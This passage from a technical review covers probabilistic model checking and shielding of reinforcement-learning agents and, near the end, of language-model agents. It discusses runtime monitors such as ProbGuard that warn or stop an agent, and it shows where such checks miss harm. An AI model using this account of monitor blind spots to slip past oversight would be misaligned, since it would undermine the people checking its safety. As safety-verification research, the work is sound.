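*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) uses such counterexamples to train agents that learn by imitating an expert. In its example, an agent crosses an 8×8 grid with some unsafe cells and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy has a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

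The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, selected from the expert's runs that reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. A random sample of the same size would have included about 2,460 unsafe runs. The learner learned that the goal was valuable, but it treated unsafe cells like any others. Its policy entered one within 64 steps with probability 82.6%.

Zhou and Li then added a PCTL limit on this probability. Whenever a candidate policy exceeds the limit, the model checker returns a counterexample, and the learner looks for a policy that stays close to the expert's behaviour and far from the paths in the counterexample. The resulting policy had a probability of 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and 4.2% with a limit of 5%, both lower than the expert's.

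### Shields

Zhou and Li's method checks whole policies, while a shield checks individual actions as the agent learns or works, and blocks or replaces those that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a penalty in the reward may not be enough to prevent accidents. An agent on slippery ground got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields that limited the probability of F "AgentLava" to 0.01 or 0.001, it fell in only a few times.

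Many shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the formula P≥1−ε [G≤n safe], which requires the agent to stay safe for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Atari games have too many states for an exact check, so the shield simulates runs in a learned model of the game and counts the safe ones. By Hoeffding's bound, 738 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, but only if the learned model is correct.

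An agent with a short horizon can fail to detect a disaster until it is unavoidable. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two cells ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in acid. By the time the robot sees the acid, it can no longer get off. To address this, they also train a safety critic, which estimates the harm beyond the horizon.

Risk can also build up from one decision to the next. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) allows an action if the agent could still stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. It doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken. If θ is 0.01, an agent may take a 1% risk on every step, as long as it could avoid all further risk afterwards. If it does this for 100 steps, the probability of harm is 1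 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, address this by giving the agent a risk budget ε for the whole run. They train a backup policy to avoid harm. At step t, the agent may take its preferred action only if the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, with the backup policy in control afterwards, is below a limit εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The limits must add up to no more than ε. For a budget of 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, each step can have a limit of 0.0005. In an endless run, the limits must shrink, for example from 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on, which keeps even P=? [F unsafe] within the budget.

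The method also handles harm that depends on the past, such as crossing a road without having pressed the button. A small automaton tracks the relevant history, and its state becomes part of the MDP's state.

These guarantees depend on the information available to the shield. RECREG can guarantee safety from the first training step only if it has the exact transition probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the transition graph is known and estimate a range for each probability during training. If an action's estimated probability of leading to harm is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Blocking it protects the agent from errors in the estimates, but can also prevent it from collecting the data that would narrow the range. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the cautious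 approach and requires P≥1−p [φ] to hold in the worst case the model permits.

*ProSh* (2025) presents a shield that needs no model and relies on a learned estimate of future costs. If the estimate is off by Δ and costs are discounted by a factor of γ per step, the agent may exceed its safety limit by up to γΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 allows an excess of up to 0.099. The possible excess shrinks to zero only as the estimate converges.

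## What checks of trained agents have found

In 2021, Nouwou Mindom and colleagues checked an agent that shares a six-by-six grid with an opponent that tries to run into it. They used PRISM to assess whether changes to the training could protect the agent.

### An agent and its opponent

The agent starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right corner, moving up, down, left or right. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for a collision, and loses 1 for entering any other cell. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or collides with the opponent, or after 100 steps. Each training run lasted 2,000 episodes, and the published figures are averages over 50 runs.

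One opponent patrolled three fixed cells near the goal, and another patrolled five. The third used Q-learning, like the agent, and earned 100 points for each collision, so it could adapt to the agent's behaviour. By the end of training, the agent collided with the learning opponent in 86% of episodes, with the three-cell patrol in 40% and with the five-cell patrol in 20%. Agents that could see their neighbouring cells collided less often, in 41%, 7% and 0% of episodes respectively.

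Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then tried three defences against the learning opponent. Two of them use reward shaping, which gives the agent extra rewards along the way. If φ(s) is a score for state s, called its potential, then a move from s to s′ earns the extra reward

γ·φ(s′) − φ(s).

Rewards of this form do not change which policies are optimal, but they can make a good policy easier to learn. One defence based the potential on the agent's distance from the goal, and another on how often the agent had entered a cell without a collision. The last defence instead changed the choice of action, so that the agent took the move with the second-highest estimated value whenever the highest-valued move would lead into the opponent.

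### Three formulas and four scenarios

After training, they built a Markov chain whose 36 states are the agent's possible cells, and used the Q-values to calculate its transition probabilities. They checked three formulas, in which g is the goal's cell:

```
P>=1 [ G F (Agent = g) ]
P=?  [ F<=100 (Agent = g) ]
P=?  [ F (Agent = g) ]
```

The formula with G F expresses repeated reachability, which is equivalent to P≥1 [F goal] if the goal is absorbing. The table shows the agent's results without a defence and with each of the three defences. We calculated the last column by dividing the total reward over training by 2,000.

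| Defence | P≥1 [G F goal] | P=? [F≤100 goal] | P=? [F goal] | Collision rate at the end | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | false | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | −104.5 |
| Shaping by distance | true | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 22.6 |
| Shaping by collision record | false | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −63.2 |
| Second-best move | false | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −100.2 |

The three answers in each row are consistent. An eventual probability of 0 means that the extracted chain has no route from the start to the goal. The rewards for the agent with the second-best-move defence fit this result. Its average reward was about −100, which is the total for an episode that runs the full 100 steps. It almost never collided, and by collision rate alone it would be the best of the four agents, but it hardly ever reached the goal.

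### Comparing the 0.1 with the rewards

The agent trained with distance-based shaping is harder to understand, because its rewards are much too high for an agent that succeeds in one episode out of ten. The following arithmetic is ours and is not in the study.

On the shortest route, the agent enters nine other cells before the goal, so a successful episode earns at most 100 − 9 = 91 points. A failed episode earns at most −100, whether it ends in a collision or at the time limit. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its episodes, its mean reward is therefore at most

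91p − 100(1 − p) = 191p − 100.

The study reports a mean reward of 29.02 at the end of training, which requires a success probability p of at least 0.68. With p = 0.1, the mean could not be higher than −80.9. The average over all of training, including the early episodes, is 22.6, which requires success in at least 64% of episodes.

The calculation assumes that the published rewards leave out the shaping term. If they include it and there is no discounting, the term adds at most 10 points to an episode, because the shaping rewards add up to the difference between the last potential and the first. The agent would still have to succeed in about 62% of episodes to reach the mean of 29.02. With strong discounting, shaping can also reward the agent for every step it spends far from the goal, and we could infer much less from the mean reward.

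The published rewards also contain errors. In the scenario with shaping by collision record, the opponent's reward has a reported standard deviation of 667. The opponent earns either 0 or 100 in an episode, so the true standard deviation cannot be much above 50. The large conflict between the rewards and the 0.1 therefore doesn't prove which is wrong.

One possible explanation is the way the chain was built. If the agent always took the move with the highest value, and that move depended only on its cell, it would follow a single fixed path. The probability of reaching the goal within 100 steps would then be either 0 or 1. A value of 0.1 requires some randomness in the chain, but Nouwou Mindom and colleagues do not give the formula they used to turn Q-values into probabilities. If that formula gives poor moves too much weight, those moves are more likely in the chain than in the agent's actual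 behavior.

Suppose an untrained agent picks one of the four directions at random on every step and stays where it is when it runs into the edge. On an empty grid, it needs about 170 steps on average to reach the opposite corner, and it gets there within 100 steps with probability 0.41. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and it also satisfies P≥1 [G F goal]. The trained agent's chain therefore does no better than random movement on the two unbounded formulas, and much worse on the bounded one.

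### What the chain leaves out

The chain has no collision state, although 5% of this agent's last 100 training episodes ended in a collision. If the chain had a collision state that ended the run, as collisions did in training, and the agent could still reach that state before the goal, there would be some chance of never reaching the goal, and P≥1 [F goal] would be false. The result "true" therefore applies to a model in which the agent can always continue.

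The chain also leaves out the opponent's position, even though the agent's next move depends on whether it sees the opponent beside it. The agent can therefore make different moves from the same cell, and the chain can only average over them. A chain that recorded both positions would need at most 36 · 36 = 1,296 states, which is very small for PRISM, and would also allow the reach-avoid formulas to be checked.

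No training episode lasted more than 100 steps, but in the extracted chain, nine runs out of ten take longer than that to reach the goal. The claim that the agent eventually reaches the goal therefore depends mostly on what happens after step 100, which the agent never experienced in training.

Nouwou Mindom and colleagues say that distance-based shaping helps the agent reach its goal with a probability of at least 10%, but they conclude that none of the four scenarios is safe. They call an agent's behaviour safe if the agent does not collide, yet they measure safety by the probability of reaching the goal within a given number of steps. Their conclusion is reasonable given a 5% collision rate, but the three formulas alone do not support it, because an agent that arrived late and never touched the opponent could produce the same results.

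### Neural-network policies

The 2022 paper that introduced the tool *COOL-MC* reports checks of neural-network policies on larger models. These are some of its results:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the induced chain | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | F water | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | F out of fuel | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | F two jobs finished | 1 |
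| Stock Market | 14,760 | 130 | F loss | 0 |
| Smart Grid | 271 | 40 | F≤1000 blackout | 0.02 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | F≤15 done | 0.23 |
| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 | F≤15 done | 0 |

Most of these properties concern harm, and only three have a step limit. Without a limit, a result of 0 means the event cannot happen in any number of steps. The taxi, for example, can never run out of fuel, because its chain has no path to an empty tank.

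The developers computed the expected time until a collision for an agent that has to dodge two moving obstacles. On a 10×10 grid, it was 471 steps. Because this time is finite, the agent is certain to collide eventually, so the query P=? [F collision] would have returned 1. It would also have returned 1 for an agent that lasted a million steps on average before colliding.

On the same task, the tool built and checked the induced chain for an 11×11 grid, which has about 1.8 million states, on a laptop. Building the chain took 65 minutes and checking it took five. The 12×12 grid, with almost three million states, was too large for the laptop.

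### A deadline on the frozen lake

Frozen Lake is small enough for us to work out how much a deadline would matter. The agent starts in one corner of a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes and has to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner. It moves in the direction it chose a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other.

The policy checked in *COOL-MC* falls into the water with probability 0.18, and its chain has 14 states and 34 transitions. These numbers match the best policy for the lake when time doesn't matter, so we can rebuild the chain. The policy is very cautious. In the starting corner, for example, it tries to walk left off the grid. Two times out of three it stays put, and otherwise it slips down to the next cell, where it needs to go.

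This caution slows the agent down. By our calculation, it eventually reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17 ≈ 0.824, but reaches it within 100 steps with probability only 0.740. About one in ten successful runs takes more than 100 steps, although the shortest route takes only six.

### Policies that choose at random

For policies that choose at random, the original tool built the chain as if the agent always took the most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the policy might take. They trained three agents with PPO and compared the two methods:

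| Task | Property | Most likely action only | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | F goal | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber | F collision | 0 | 1 |
| Avoidance | F≤100 collision | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. If the agent always takes its most likely action, its chain has 8,192 states and no path to a collision. If it sometimes takes other actions, the chain grows to 40,960 states and the agent collides with probability one. Checking only the most likely actions therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe when it chooses at random.

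The result of 1 does not show whether collisions are common or extremely rare. A query with a 100-step limit would show this, but Gross and Spieker used such a limit only for Avoidance.

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and an episode ends when it reaches the other side or a car hits it. Because a collision ends the episode, P=? [F goal] counts it as a failure, unlike in the grid-world study. The training record is also consistent with the model here. The chicken earns 1 point for crossing and nothing otherwise, so its average reward of 0.78 over 100 episodes means it crossed 78 times. The 95% interval for its success probability is about 0.69 to 0.86, which includes the checker's 0.7.

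Including every action can make a check much slower. For Avoidance, the number of states rose from 625 to 15,625 and the checking time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes, although the probability stayed the same.

### Abstractions that lose track of time

Some researchers leave out deadlines because their models cannot express them. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) studies three agents that collect flags in a building with security cameras. The full model has about 820 million states, so the paper checks a smaller, abstract one. A single transition in the abstract model can stand for a whole sequence of moves, such as walking from a hall into a room, so counting transitions does not give the number of steps the agents take.

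The abstraction preserves whether an agent reaches the goal, but not how many moves it takes. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore use a part of PCTL without the "next" and "bounded until" operators. They can require that all agents reach the goal with probability at least 0.8, but not that they do so within 100 moves.

They generated 1,000 joint policies for the abstract model, and Storm found only one that met all their requirements. They then trained neural networks to follow it and tested the result in 10,000 runs, repeating the experiment five times. The model assumes the lowest detection risk when it predicts arrivals, so we give the capture probabilities for the same assumption:

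| Agent | Reaches the goal: model | Reaches the goal: test | Caught: model | Caught: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.986 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.873 | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.058 | 0.052 |

The cameras caught the agents about as often as the model predicts, but agent 3 reached the goal less often than predicted. In the test, it was caught or reached the goal in only 92.6% of runs. In the other 7.4%, it had done neither when the episode ended, which suggests that it ran out of time. El Mqirmi and colleagues suspect that the agents had too little practice in carrying on after a teammate had been caught. Checking a formula without a deadline cannot predict failures of this kind, because an agent in the abstract model always has time to finish.

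Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, build the mission's duration into the model instead. They reduce a robot's situation to five levels of risk, based mainly on its distance from the nearest obstacle, with a crash as the last level. They estimate the transition probabilities between levels from 300 simulated runs. A second, much simpler chain ends the mission on each step with probability 1/L, where L is the average mission length in the test data.

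The safety property is P=? [F mission complete]. It has no step limit, but the mission's length still affects the result because a longer mission gives the robot more chances to crash. The model makes that length random. If L is 200, 37% of missions in the model take more than 200 steps, even if every real mission takes almost exactly 200.

In Dong and colleagues' model, a mission is complete if it ends without a crash, wherever the robot is. A robot that circled at a safe distance from every obstacle would therefore complete its mission with probability one, although the researchers point out that a vehicle that drives in circles may be safe but is unacceptable.

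### Language models as policies

Researchers have begun to apply the same checks to agents that use large language models. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC so that a language model can serve as the policy. The program describes the current state in a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, and extracts an action from the reply. It then builds the chain the same way as for a neural network.

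The transition probabilities come from an MDP that the user writes. The language model adds no randomness, because Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same reply. A commercial agent that samples its replies would produce a different Markov chain, and the Crazy Climber example shows that this difference can matter a lot.

One study tested five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The three properties it checked all concern harm and have no step limit. On Frozen Lake, four of the models fell into the water with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, so they reached the frisbee in at most 4% of runs. The comparison policy, trained by reinforcement learning, fell in with probability 0.18. These results do not carry over to the much larger models in use today.

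The fifth model, Mistral 7B, can never reach the frisbee. Its chain has only four states, and any route to the frisbee passes through at least seven cells, counting the first and the last. The agent never leaves a small part of the ice, so its probability of falling into the water is 0, which looks like the best result in the study. Checking P=? [F goal] would also have returned 0 and shown that the agent never reaches the goal.

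Querying the language model takes most of the time. One model that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and did not finish the stock market task within the five-hour limit.

The method also requires the agent to decide from the current state alone. Most language-model agents remember their earlier steps, so a state would have to include the whole conversation. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), this makes the state space effectively infinite and an explicit model infeasible, so it estimates probabilities from sampled runs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies formulas with a step limit to language model outputs, not to an agent's path to a goal.

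### Chains learned from an agent's behaviour

Another way to get a finite chain is to record only a few facts about each situation. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) do this in *ProbGuard* for a household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini. A state might record whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They estimate the chain's probabilities by counting the transitions between such states in recorded runs.

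While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that it will never enter an unsafe state from its current one, written P=? [G !unsafe]. If this probability is below a threshold, the program adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Its probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so it gets a warning. In experiments, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

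The query has no step limit, so its result is sensitive to how the program treats transitions that nobody has seen. For the household agent, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add one to the count of every transition they consider possible. Suppose the agent has left a state 184 times without entering an unsafe state, and they consider five next states possible, one of them unsafe. The estimated risk is then 1/189, or about 0.5% per step. If that risk stayed the same at every step, the agent's probability of staying safe would be 0.59 over 100 steps and 0 without a limit. The result is less extreme if the chain includes a safe end to the task, but it still depends partly on a transition that may not exist.

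They also tested the method on Apollo, a system for driving cars that does not use a language model. Here several of the rules have deadlines. One requires the car to start moving within 100 time units of a green light if the road is clear. Each unit lasts a tenth of a second, so the car has ten seconds. To check such a rule, the program adds a countdown to the chain:

1. When the light turns green and the road is clear, set the countdown to 100.
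2. Reduce it by one on each step until the car moves.
3. If the countdown runs out first, enter a violation state and stay there.

The program then computes the probability that the car never enters the violation state. The property therefore has a deadline for each response but no limit on the length of the drive.

The program raised an alarm before the violation in all seven driving scenarios. It warned of one collision 13 seconds ahead with a threshold of 0.3 and 39 seconds ahead with a threshold of 0.7. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 recorded drives, which they acknowledge is far too few for a formal guarantee. The experiment shows that a rough chain can give useful warnings, but it doesn't establish that the chain's probabilities are accurate.

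Work of this kind is still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, includes only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard, and none that uses PRISM-style PCTL to check the plans of language-model agents. It also mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. They use the rule language Datalog to compute upper bounds on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, for example because a personal-data detector sometimes fails. The bounds hold even if such failures are correlated.

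The survey proposes PCTL formulas for language-model agents as a next step. One example is that an agent should access data without authenticating first with a probability below 0.01. In PRISM's notation, this could be written as

```
P<0.01 [ !"authenticated" U "access" ]
```

No step limit is needed here, because the question is settled as soon as the agent either authenticates or accesses the data. Gathering enough evidence is difficult, however. If a tester watched 30 independent runs and saw no unauthorized access, its true probability could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, almost ten times the probability limit.
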